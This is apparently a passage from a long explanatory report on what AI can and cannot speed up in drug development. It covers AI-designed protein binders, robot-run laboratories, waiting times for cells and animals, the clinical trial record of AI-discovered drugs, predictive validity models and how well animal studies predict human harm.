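The other two kinds of saving help even when the places affect one another. A designer who guessed well enough to need only three rounds would finish in 18 weeks. Robots that cut the making step from four weeks to one would shorten five rounds to 15 weeks, and both improvements together would cut the total to nine weeks.

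### Better first guesses

AI has improved most at designing proteins that bind to a target. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could do this using reasoning and ordinary computer code. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) describes the main experiment. GPT-6.2 drew the three-dimensional shapes of very small proteins meant to attach to five human targets. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then chose the amino acids that should fold into each shape, and two more, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, screened out designs that looked unlikely to work. OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, tested the remaining 322.

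Of these, 35 bound to their targets, or 10.9%. Every target had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA. For comparison, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) cites a 19% success rate from the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes. The comparison is only rough because the two projects did not use all the same targets.

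GPT-6 did much better when it started from antibodies that already worked. It rewrote the three target-binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small, simple antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound their targets. It also rewrote parts of five antibodies used as medicines, and 179 of 272 versions (66%) still bound their targets. These rates are useful for improving an existing antibody but are weak evidence of how often the model could invent a new one.

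*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes campaigns in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview design proteins that bind to chosen targets. The models received a list of targets, a computing budget and a 16,000-word guide to how experts run such a project. They read about each target, chose where on its surface a protein should attach, installed open-source design programs and submitted 30 ranked designs per target within 24 to 48 hours. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, which no person had changed, and 354 of 1,320 (27%) bound, with at least one success on 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic considers 10 to 15% typical for the field, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

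A success rate can be turned into a number of designs to order. At 10.9%, the chance that at least one of 20 designs binds is

1 − 0.891²⁰ ≈ 0.90, or 90%.

But the success rate was below average for hard targets such as TrkA. If OpenAI divided its designs evenly among the targets, it tested about 64 against TrkA, and one worked. At that rate, a laboratory would need nearly 150 designs for the same 90% chance. It could test either number in one round. Earlier methods needed tens of thousands of designs, but laboratories could often screen those together too, so a higher success rate reduces the cost of finding a first binder more than the time.

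The larger time saving may come from designs that bind tightly at the first attempt, because chemists otherwise spend further rounds strengthening a weak binder. Claude's best design against RBX1, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction, bound at 3.9 nanomolar, while the winner of a recent open competition bound at 45 nanomolar in the same test (a lower concentration means tighter binding). Of Claude's 354 binders, 194 bound below 100 nanomolar and 42 below 1 nanomolar. But Shanehsazzadeh did not run a matching project with human experts, so the number of rounds saved is unknown.

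Claude could not tell which targets its designs would fail to bind until the designs were tested in the laboratory. None of its 90 designs for MBP, a bacterial protein included as a test, bound to it, even though the prediction programs had scored them almost as highly as designs for targets where Claude succeeded.

### What binding shows

A binding test usually puts the designed protein and its target together without the rest of the body. A protein that sticks to its target may not block or activate it, since it may attach to a part that doesn't matter. The test also can't show whether the target matters in the disease. OpenAI published no figures for how tightly its new proteins bound, how strongly they acted on cells or whether they were toxic. Shanehsazzadeh measured how tightly the designs bound but didn't test their effect on the target.

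The next step, animal testing, can also be difficult because an animal's version of the target may differ slightly from the human one. The laboratories tested 233 of the Claude designs that bound a human target on the mouse version too, and 130 bound both. For PD-L1, a target of several cancer drugs, only 2 of 36 did. A company could learn little from giving the other 34 to ordinary mice, and might have to make a second protein just for the animal tests.

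Tests in living cells are more informative than binding tests, but they take longer because the cells need time to respond. OpenAI, working with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences, used a specialised model to redesign natural proteins and then tested the results in human cells. More than 30% of the model's suggestions worked better than the natural protein.

### AI-run laboratories

In the most thorough public test of an automated laboratory, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to robots at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, to find cheaper ways to make protein without living cells. This method mixes DNA with the contents of broken-open bacteria and a supply of chemicals. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the model chose the recipes, the robots mixed them and measured the protein, and the model used the results to choose the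 next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes.

The best one produced a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that people still picked the problem, set the limits of the search and prepared the materials. The biggest improvement came in the third round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and a paper describing the record it was trying to beat. The team also switched to better DNA and a better bacterial extract in that round, so it isn't known how much of the improvement was due to the model.

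There is some evidence that GPT-5 contributed ideas of its own. Before it had seen the paper, it proposed replacing one expensive group of ingredients with a cheaper one, a change that had been central to the previous record. GPT-5 planned 480 plates, each a tray with 384 small wells, and the team found basic design errors in only two. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory held the previous record, called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to his laboratory's. But he told Scientific American that the project was "a pretty big deal" and that automated laboratories could help medicines reach patients sooner.

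The six rounds took about six months, although these reactions give results the same day. Even the three rounds that led to the record took two months. Ginkgo's robots let the team test more recipes at once, about 6,000 per round, but there is little evidence from the project that they made each round much shorter. Preparing materials and fixing problems can take far longer than the reaction.

GPT-5 also improved DNA cloning, which many laboratories do every week. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had the model propose changes to a standard method and revise them over several rounds of experiments. The final version was 79 times as efficient as the original. That should save time when a cloning attempt would otherwise have failed, or when a laboratory needs a very large collection of DNA variants. But the process isn't 79 times as fast, because the bacteria still need time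 to grow.

The Claude protein campaigns had a similar limit. Design took one or two days, but making and testing the proteins still takes weeks, according to The Next Web. If design takes two days and laboratory work takes three weeks, using AI to cut design to two minutes would shorten each round of design and testing by less than a tenth.

### Work that robots do badly

Robots are good at moving measured amounts of liquid between plates, and the Ginkgo project consisted largely of such work. Other laboratory jobs are much less regular. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the ageing research company NewLimit, told the AI publication Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology because they repeat a fixed sequence of movements, while a biologist makes many small decisions in response to faint signals. He added that engineers cannot yet build anything like the human hand.

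Kimmel thinks superintelligent AI and better hardware could make self-running laboratories more realistic. Transformer estimates that robots will need years, if not decades, before they can handle wriggling mouse pups or feel when an electrode has gone in wrong.

Noticing that something has gone wrong is also hard. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose London laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. A chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with the reaction. Rodriques argues that a robot would need to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that should not be there. An AI with a good camera might now recognise the film, but someone would first have to fit the camera and let the AI investigate things outside its instructions.

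When robots are too clumsy for an experiment, an AI can tell human technicians what to do instead. The robots' clumsiness therefore mainly limits how many delicate experiments a laboratory can run at once. Only a certain number of people can operate on a mouse, and training more takes time.

### Waiting for cells and animals

Human cells in a dish divide about once a day. If a biologist edits a gene in one cell and needs a million copies of it, the cells must double 20 times, which takes about 20 days. A thousand robots could grow a thousand edited cells side by side, but each would still need 20 days. Starting with more cells saves time in many experiments, but not when all of them must descend from a single cell.

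Animal experiments take longer. A mouse is pregnant for about three weeks, and her pups need another six to eight weeks before they can breed. Combining several mutations by crossing mice may therefore take most of a year. Old mice would help to test the osteoporosis drug, but a mouse takes about two years to grow old. A well-organised laboratory can avoid some of this delay by buying mice that are already old, but not when it is testing whether a drug given from youth lengthens life. Kimmel points out that nobody can run such measurements on a large scale in primates, and many monkeys live for more than 20 years.

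Some measurements also prevent biologists from following a single cell over time. To read all the messages that a cell's genes are producing, a laboratory normally breaks the cell open, which kills it. Suppose a gene is active in half of a tumour's cells before treatment and in half of them a week later. The same cells might have kept it active throughout, or every cell might have switched. Sampling more dead cells would not show which had happened, and the difference could matter a great deal to someone trying to learn why a tumour stopped responding to a drug.

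### How far could better methods move the limits?

McCarty, a founding editor of the publisher Asimov Press, thinks that many of these delays come from biologists' current methods and that better methods could shorten them. One proposal is to replace *E. coli*, the bacterium that most laboratories use to copy DNA, with something faster. *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes at best, while *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium from a salt marsh, divides every 9.4 minutes. Growing one cell into about a billion takes 30 doublings, or 10 hours for *E. coli* and 4.7 for *Vibrio*, which can shorten an overnight wait to an afternoon. McCarty estimates that bacteria growing twice as fast, or a way to clone DNA without living cells, would save a day or two per experiment.

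This is a realistic saving because the bacteria are used only to copy DNA, so other changes in them don't matter as long as the copies are accurate. Speeding up human cells is riskier. Rapid, uncontrolled division is a feature of cancer, so a liver cell altered to divide every few hours might no longer respond to a drug as a normal liver cell would, and the experiment could give the wrong result.

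McCarty also wants much cheaper DNA. The price of making one DNA letter fell from about $20 in 2000 to $0.10 in 2024, though it had stopped falling around 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters, which cost about $300. The DNA for testing 1,000 such proteins would cost $300,000, and a hundredfold fall in price would reduce this to $3,000. Cheaper DNA would mainly let laboratories test more designs at once, which would save time when one large round of testing replaced several small ones.

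New measuring tools could make a bigger difference, because biologists could use them to answer questions that they can't answer by running more of today's experiments. McCarty describes two methods that leave the cell alive. In one, called Live-seq, a very fine needle removes a tiny drop of a cell's contents for analysis. In the other, researchers engineer cells to package and release some of their genetic messages, which biologists can collect repeatedly. Either method might distinguish the two tumours in the example above. Both disturb the cell somewhat, and the needle suits small numbers of cells better than millions.

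New methods have sped up biology experiments before. Researchers once needed a year or more to produce a mouse with a chosen mutation, because they altered stem cells first and then bred several generations. With CRISPR, they can alter the embryo directly and often have the mouse within a few months. Pregnancy takes as long as before, but the method needs fewer generations. Amodei expects powerful AI to produce more tools of this kind, and they seem a more promising way to save time than adding robots to existing methods.

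AI and robots could remove many delays from the search for a drug candidate, especially in work with DNA, proteins and bacteria. For the osteoporosis pill, faster chemistry and better guesses might save months. AI and robots would help much less with a study of how a year on the drug affects animals' bones. An AI could choose a better dose, and robots could weigh the animals every day, but the final result would still take a year.

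## Why do AI-designed drugs still fail in patients?

Researchers first gave people a drug designed with AI in January 2020. Since then, more than a hundred such drugs have entered trials, but the FDA has not approved any of them. They have done well in Phase 1 trials, which test safety. But they seem to fail about as often as other drugs in Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug helps patients. A likely reason is that companies choose drugs using laboratory tests that are fast and precise, but whose results are only weakly related to what happens in patients.

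### The trial record

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) was the first study to measure how often these drugs succeed in trials. It examined drugs from biotechnology companies built around AI and found a success rate of 80–90% in Phase 1. The usual range is 40–65%, according to Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024). In Phase 2, the study found a success rate of about 40%, close to the historical average.

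The whole analysis covered only about two dozen molecules, as the business scholar Santoro (2026) notes. The investment data firm PitchBook gives the same success rates and counts only ten completed trials, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. If ten drugs had finished Phase 2, a 40% success rate would mean that four succeeded. PitchBook puts the current industry average at 29%. Even if the AI drugs had only that chance of success, at least four out of ten would succeed about a third of the time.

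The label "AI-discovered" also has no agreed definition. It can mean that AI found the target, designed the molecule, or spotted a new use for an old drug. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a consultancy's survey, reports that the 2024 analysis found 67 AI-discovered molecules among 6,147 drugs in development, but only 24 drugs with an AI-discovered target. The early record is therefore mostly a test of how well AI designs molecules.

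The high Phase 1 success rate may mean that AI designs molecules that people tolerate well, but it may also have causes other than good design. A company that picks a familiar target already knows roughly what blocking it does to the body. Large companies now often use Phase 1 to drop weak drugs, but a start-up with only one or two drugs has more reason to continue testing them.

IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports a larger count, presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, that covered 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies. Sixty had completed Phase 1 and only eight had completed Phase 2, not necessarily successfully. Eight is fewer than PitchBook's ten, so the two counts must define an AI drug differently. Neither has enough Phase 2 results to distinguish a modest improvement from no improvement.

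These results also lag behind AI's current abilities. In the 2026 count, the median company took six and a half years from its founding to its first human trial. Most drugs with Phase 2 results today therefore come from software written around 2020 or earlier. None come from the general-purpose models that designed proteins in 2026, so the results can't show how well a drug designed by those models would do.

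### Rentosertib and REC-994

Rentosertib is the best-documented drug for which AI both found the target and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. One of the company's AI systems picked out the protein TNIK as the target, and another designed a molecule to block it. Santoro reports that the company went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months, compared with the usual four to six years, and spent roughly $2.6 million.

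In the Phase 2a trial, a small, early Phase 2 trial, 71 patients in China took either the drug, on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo for 12 weeks. Doctors measured how much air each patient could blow out after a deep breath. Patients on the highest dose, 60 mg once a day, gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on placebo lost an average of 20.3. Patients with this disease normally lose lung capacity over time, so a lasting gain would be unusual.

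But the trial was mainly a test of safety, and each group had only about 18 patients. The report in *Nature Medicine* gives 95% confidence intervals, which reflect statistical uncertainty, of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 millilitres for placebo. Given these ranges, the true difference between the two groups could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 millilitres. The report highlights an improvement only at the highest dose, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

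Insilico is now running a Phase 3 trial designed to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. The first patient received the drug on 9 September 2026. Even if every other patient had started the same day, treatment would not end until September 2027.

REC-994 shows why a promising early result needs such a trial. Recursion, another company built around AI, tested the drug against cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of fragile blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. In Phase 2, the clusters shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025 because, according to Santoro, the signs of benefit had not held up.

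Cost may also have influenced Recursion's decision to drop the drug. The company had recently merged with a rival, Exscientia, and dropped two other drugs at the same time to save money. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the choice was "data-driven" and a planned result of the merger. A richer company might have paid for a larger trial, though the fading benefit would have made that a poor investment.

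Other AI drugs failed more plainly:

- Exscientia and its Japanese partner abandoned DSP-1181, the drug that entered human trials in January 2020, two years later.
- BenevolentAI tested BEN-2293, a cream for eczema, in 91 adults for 28 days. It was safe but missed its goals for itch and inflammation.
- Verge Genomics tested a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. A blood marker of nerve damage rose in patients on the drug, when the company had expected it to fall. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, counts it among the field's high-profile setbacks.
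- Schrödinger stopped a cancer drug, SGR-2921, after the treatment killed two patients in Phase 1.

### The drugs closest to approval

Zasocitinib, Takeda's pill for psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly patches of skin, is the AI-designed drug nearest to approval. HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026) reports that the FDA accepted the application on the basis of Phase 3 results from nearly 3,000 people. The FDA expects to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

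News outlets have called zasocitinib an AI-designed pill, but that is disputed. The companies Nimbus and Schrödinger began work on it around 2016 using physics-based computer simulations. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reports that Nimbus also used machine learning. Neither company discovered the target, a protein called TYK2 that helps drive inflammation. Bristol Myers Squibb already had its own TYK2 drug, Sotyktu, which won approval in 2022. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, that will be good evidence that computers can help improve a molecule, but not that they can find the right target.

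The same is true of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that Generate:Biomedicines engineered with AI. It blocks TSLP, a protein that an approved asthma drug already blocks. In a Phase 1 trial in 96 patients, the antibody took about 89 days to fall to half its level in the body. The company then began Phase 3 in December 2025 and plans to enrol about 1,600 people in two trials.

Moderna and Merck use AI differently in their cancer treatment intismeran. They make a separate version for each patient, using AI to select which of the tumour's mutations the immune system should attack. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) call this perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but they describe it as more a way to make decisions for individuals than to develop drugs. The companies have announced that a Phase 3 trial of intismeran with Merck's existing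 drug Keytruda met its goals of keeping cancer from returning and spreading. This is the best clinical result so far for a treatment that depends on AI, although the trial did not show how much of the benefit came from using AI to select the mutations.

| Drug | Disease | What AI or simulation contributed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | A better molecule for a known target | FDA decision due in March 2027 |
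| Intismeran | Skin cancer | Choice of mutations to attack in each patient | Phase 3 trial met its goals |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | A longer-lasting antibody for a known target | In Phase 3 |
| Rentosertib | Lung scarring | The target and the molecule | In Phase 3 |

Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, has no drug in this table. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $5 billion funding round on 17 November and said it was moving its first programmes towards clinical trials. It had not started a trial by early December, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had predicted trials by the end of 2025 and later by the end of 2026. There is no evidence yet of how the company's molecules act in people, though the delay does not mean that they are poor.

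### Predictive validity

In 2016, Jack Scannell, who named Eroom's law, and Jim Bosley proposed an explanation for why better technology so often fails to produce more medicines. They built a mathematical model of how companies choose among drug candidates. Its main quantity is predictive validity, or how closely results in a test system track results in patients, measured as a correlation, r. A test with an r of 0 is useless for choosing a drug, while one with an r of 1 ranks the candidates perfectly.

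A simplified version of the model shows how this works. Suppose a company tests N candidates and takes the one with the highest score into trials. Both the test scores and the true benefits follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, and each is measured in standard deviations from the average. Then:

expected true benefit of the chosen drug = r × expected highest score among N candidates

Multiplying by r is necessary because the winner's high score is partly luck. With r = 0.40, a candidate that scores 3 standard deviations above average has an expected true benefit of only 0.40 × 3 = 1.2 standard deviations above average.

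| Candidates tested | Expected highest score | r | Expected true benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 0.40 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.54 | 1.75 |

Testing a hundred times as many candidates raises the expected benefit from 1.30 to 1.75. Raising the test's r from 0.40 to about 0.54 produces the same increase without testing more candidates. With the better test, a company could reach the original 1.30 by testing only about 75 candidates.

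The gain is clearer if a drug must pass a threshold to be worth approving. Suppose the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above average, which about one candidate in 160 meets. The chosen drug has roughly a 10% chance of meeting it in the first row of the table, and about a 20% chance in either of the other rows. In the first case, about nine in ten chosen drugs would fail, even though each had looked like the best of a thousand candidates.

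Testing more candidates helps less and less because extreme scores are rare. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 candidates raises the expected benefit only from 1.30 to 1.37. But the expected benefit rises in proportion to r, the predictive validity. Scannell and Bosley concluded that a change of 0.1 in predictive validity, which many drug developers would consider too small to notice, could matter as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

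They also suggested why predictive validity may have fallen over the decades. A drug that kills bacteria in a dish, at a concentration that is safe in the blood, will often kill them in a patient. That test worked so well that companies used it to find many good antibiotics and then had less reason to keep using it. The diseases that remain untreated are often the ones without a good test, such as Alzheimer's.

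Real drugs do not follow the model exactly. Most candidates probably have no useful effect, so their true benefits do not form a bell curve. The bigger practical problem is that companies rarely know r. To measure it, they would have to compare test results with patient results for many drugs, including ones that scored badly, which they seldom give to patients.

The model fits AI's current strengths and weaknesses well. In *AI in Drug R&D*, the physician and biotechnology adviser Shaywitz (2026) points out that databases list more than a million molecules that act on some biological target, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market. AI can find many more such molecules without adding many marketed drugs. Shaywitz also cites Scannell's warning that an AI trained on data from poor biological models will mostly produce wrong answers faster.

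Better tests are also scarce because companies have less commercial incentive to develop them. A company can patent a new molecule and keep most of the profit, but once it has shown that a test predicts patients' results, its competitors can often use the test too. Shaywitz suggests that public funders, disease foundations and groups of companies may have to pay for this work.

### Where a gain is worth most

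A drug's overall chance of approval is the product of its chances at each stage, so raising any one of them by a fifth raises the overall chance by a fifth. At Chancellor's success rates, such an improvement in Phase 1, Phase 2 or Phase 3 would raise the overall rate from 6.7% to 8.0%.

The savings differ, because a drug that fails late has already used up more money. Santoro gives average costs of about $4 million for a Phase 1 study, $13 million for Phase 2, and $20 million or often far more for Phase 3. If Phase 3 costs $100 million, which is within Epistemic AI's range, the trial cost per approved drug is:

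($4 million + 0.473 × $13 million + 0.132 × $100 million) ÷ 0.067 ≈ $350 million

The calculation multiplies the costs of Phase 2 and Phase 3 by the share of drugs that reach each phase, then divides by 0.067 to include the cost of failures. The result is far below the usual estimates of $1 billion or more because it leaves out laboratory work and the cost of capital.

| Change | Overall success | Trial cost per approved drug |
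|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | $350 million |
| Phase 1 pass rate rises by a fifth, to 56.8% | 8.0% | $340 million |
| Phase 2 pass rate rises by a fifth, to 33.6% | 8.0% | $325 million |
| Phase 3 pass rate rises by a fifth, to 66.0% | 8.0% | $292 million |

A gain in Phase 1 saves the least because the company must then pay for more Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, most of which still fail. The Boston Consulting Group, which carried out the 2024 analysis, estimated that AI would roughly double a drug's chance of reaching the market, from 5–10% to 9–18%, if Phase 3 success stayed at its usual level. In the example here, raising the Phase 1 pass rate to 85% would raise overall success from 6.7% to 12.0%, but would cut the trial cost per approved drug only from $350 million to $323 million.

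By this measure, a proportional gain in Phase 3 saves the most money, but Phase 2 still matters most because its success rate has much more room to improve. Overall success would rise to about 24% if every drug passed Phase 2 and the later rates stayed the same, compared with about 12% if every drug passed Phase 3.

Better knowledge of a disease would also help in both phases, since lack of efficacy is the main cause of failure in each. If companies chose better targets and both pass rates rose by a fifth, overall success would reach 9.6%. They could also use that knowledge to drop bad ideas before Phase 1, which would save money without showing up in any pass rate.

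In a 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Andreas Bender and colleagues, including Scannell and Shaywitz, compared the effects of equal improvements in speed, cost and success across the whole drug development process. They found that improving clinical success, especially around Phase 2, helps most. Yet much AI research still concentrates on finding molecules that bind to a target, because labelled data for that task is plentiful. Bender and his colleagues called the evidence that AI has improved results in patients "disappointingly limited".

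### Koller and the missing biology

Daphne Koller, a computer scientist who founded the drug company insitro, thinks AI will eventually transform health but that people misunderstand what is holding it back. In Shaywitz's account, Koller divides drug discovery into three tasks: finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to patients. AI has advanced most in the second, which Koller compares to getting very good at making keys, often for the wrong locks.

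Koller argues that AI-designed drugs still fail because nobody has measured enough human biology for an AI to work out the right mechanisms. The companion to her essay in Deep Phenotype estimates how much is missing. Humans have about 19,400 protein-coding genes and at least several hundred cell types. Switching off each gene in each cell type would take on the order of ten million experiments, even without varying the dose, timing or disease state. Biologists have done roughly a thousandth of those experiments.

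The total amount of data can hide this gap. Public collections hold measurements of well over a hundred million cells, but most of those cells were only observed, and biologists have disturbed genes or added drugs in fewer than a hundred kinds of cell. AlphaFold could get more out of its training data because proteins fold by much the same rules in every species, so it could learn something about human proteins from bacterial ones. An AI can learn little about Alzheimer's disease from bacteria because the disease is much more specific to humans.

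Koller proposes building models before scientists fill the whole gap. Each model would cover only the biology relevant to a particular disease and be built from experiments chosen for that purpose. Her own company does this kind of work, so she has a commercial interest in the argument.

The weaker part of Koller's case is the claim that drug developers need to understand the mechanism. As Shaywitz notes, human genetics, a reliable blood marker or even an unexplained statistical pattern could predict benefit without a full explanation of the disease. The prediction needs to hold up in patients, and checking that usually requires human data.

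Companies have responded to the uncertainty by concentrating on familiar targets. About 2% of the targets under active study, 37 in all, account for a quarter of all drug-target pairs, with an average of about 90 drugs each. Choosing a proven target is sensible for a single company, because the drug is less likely to fail for lack of efficacy. But patients will usually benefit less from another drug against one of these targets than from the first drug against a different one.

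AI could make this crowding worse by making it cheaper to design another molecule for a popular target, but it isn't clear that AI caused the crowding. Companies are also still pursuing new targets. About 350 entered the pipeline between 2020 and 2024, although around 70% of them were still in preclinical testing.

### Booth's warning about too many drugs

Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who funds young biotechnology companies, described the likely result in October 2026 as "drug abundance". Booth considers himself a believer in AI for biology, but according to *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026), he expects the extra drugs to worsen the industry's productivity problem, at least in the near term. Pearlman reaches a similar conclusion from the biology, comparing Phase 2 to a toll booth with a single slow lane, where a Ferrari gets through no faster than an old Toyota.

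Suppose the industry can pay for 100 Phase 2 trials a year, and 28 of the drugs succeed. AI then triples the number of candidates waiting to enter Phase 2. If companies can't tell which are best, they will still run 100 trials and get 28 successes, but they will have spent more on finding candidates. If investors pay for all 300 trials, 84 drugs will succeed, but at three times the cost. Many of the 84 may also act on the same few targets and compete for the same patients.

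The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz makes a similar point in *Uneven Frontiers*. The pipeline has doubled, but the FDA still approves about 50 new drugs a year. The firm concludes that development and trials, rather than discovery, have been the main bottleneck. But a drug that entered the pipeline in 2022 would normally not win approval until the 2030s, so the recent growth has not had time to show up fully in approvals. The firm also has a financial stake in the question, since it helped fund the AI drug-design company Isomorphic Labs in November.

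Having more drug candidates does help. A company can drop one at the first sign of trouble because it has others to pursue, and cheap design could make it worthwhile to work on rare diseases. When several drugs act on the same target, competition can lower prices and sometimes produces a much better medicine.

### Could AI still improve efficacy?

Zasocitinib is one such medicine. Takeda tested it directly against Sotyktu in Phase 3, and *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial* (Chu) reports that zasocitinib worked better. After 16 weeks, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu. Both drugs act on the same protein, so the improvement came from the design of the molecule. A drug that binds its target more selectively can often be given at a dose that blocks the target all day without affecting similar proteins.

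Another important cause of failure is that too little of a drug reaches the diseased tissue, according to a 2022 review by Sun and colleagues that Deep Phenotype cites. AI might design drugs that reach it more reliably, which weakens the claim that AI's chemistry skills cannot help with efficacy. But scientists would first need to collect more data, because they rarely measure how much of a drug reaches each human tissue.

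AI may also help choose better targets. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a summary of the 2024 analysis, Jayanth expects this to improve results in Phases 2 and 3. Human genetics gives some idea of the possible gain. About two-thirds of the drugs the FDA approved in 2021 had genetic evidence supporting their targets. Suppose a drug has a 5% chance of approval without this evidence and a 13% chance with it, in line with the 2.6-fold advantage of genetically supported drugs. If the share of programmes with genetic support rose from 10% to 50%, average success would rise from 5.8% to 9.0%. AI could find more of these genetic links, but some diseases have few useful genetic variants.

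Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, hopes to double the number of promising drugs the company successfully tests in late-stage trials. He told MIT Technology Review that AI was already helping, but gradually. "This isn't solved in a day by AI," he said, according to Newsroom America.

AI could also raise predictive validity by combining several weak tests. If two tests each have r = 0.40 and their errors are unrelated, averaging their scores gives an r of about 0.53. In the earlier example, that would help almost as much as testing a hundred times as many candidates. AI could do better still if it also weighted the tests by how reliable each one is for a given kind of drug.

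The gain from adding a test depends on the tests going wrong in different ways. If a company tests an Alzheimer's drug in two strains of mice that don't get the human disease, a misleading result in one strain will probably show up in the other too. Adding a test on human brain tissue might help more than adding the second strain, even if the tissue test were no more accurate than the mouse tests.

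## Can cell models and simulations replace animal studies?

Companies test new drugs on animals mainly to avoid harming the first people who take them. Tests on human cells and computer simulations can already serve part of this purpose, and governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union want them used more. But nobody has a replacement for watching what a drug does to a whole body over several months. Replacing animals would also save less time than the length of the studies suggests, because the longest ones run alongside human trials.

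### What animal studies are for

Researchers use animals to find a safe first dose for people, see which organs a drug can harm, measure how the body absorbs and clears it, and look for signs that it works. Safety studies normally use healthy animals, but tests of whether a drug works need animals with a condition like the human disease. For the osteoporosis pill, researchers could remove rats' ovaries, which makes their bones thin much as women's do after menopause.

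Safety studies normally need two species, one of them not a rodent. Rats and dogs are the usual pair, according to *The basics of preclinical drug development for neurodegenerative disease indications*. Companies often test antibodies in monkeys instead, because many antibodies don't bind to the rat or dog version of their target. Researchers give groups of animals different daily doses, and pathologists then examine dozens of their tissues to find the highest dose that causes no harm.

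Suppose that dose is 50 mg per kilogram of body weight in rats and 10 mg in dogs. Small animals usually clear drugs faster for their weight, so toxicologists divide the rat dose by 6.2 and the dog dose by 1.8 to get equivalent human doses of 8.1 and 5.6 mg per kilogram. They then divide the lower figure by ten for safety, so a 60-kilogram volunteer would start on about 33 mg.

An animal study must last at least as long as the human trial it supports, with a minimum of two weeks, according to EUPATI (2015), a European programme that teaches patients about drug development. For trials longer than six months, companies generally need six months of dosing in rodents and nine in a non-rodent species. They usually run a 28-day study before the first human dose and the longer ones later. Studies of cancer risk, which take about two years in rats, often finish only when the drug is close to approval.

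### How well animals predict harm

*Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) describes the design of the best-known comparison of drug harms in animals and people, published in 2000. Twelve companies pooled data on 150 drugs that had caused 221 harms in people and checked, for each harm, whether the drug had damaged the same organ in animals. It had in 71% of cases. Tests in non-rodents alone would have revealed 63% of the harms, and tests in rodents alone 43%. Because every drug in the set had harmed people, the comparison could not show how often drugs that people tolerate harm animals.

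The IQ Consortium, a group of drug companies, later compared animal and human results for 182 drugs, including harmless ones. Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Six decades of evidence*, give the main figures:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of human harms that also appeared in animals | 48% |
| Specificity | Share of cases without human harm in which animals were also unharmed | 84% |
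| Positive predictive value | Chance of human harm if animals were harmed | 43% |
| Negative predictive value | Chance of no human harm if animals were unharmed | 86% |

These four figures are consistent only if people were unharmed in about 80% of cases. Assuming every drug was safe, without any tests, would therefore have been right 80% of the time, compared with 86% for a clean animal result. Out of 100 cases, 20 would involve human harm, and the animal tests would flag about 10 of those, along with 13 of the 80 harmless cases. Of the remaining 77 or so clean results, 67 would be correct. A clean result therefore lowered the chance of harm only from 20% to about 14%, while a bad one raised it to 43%.

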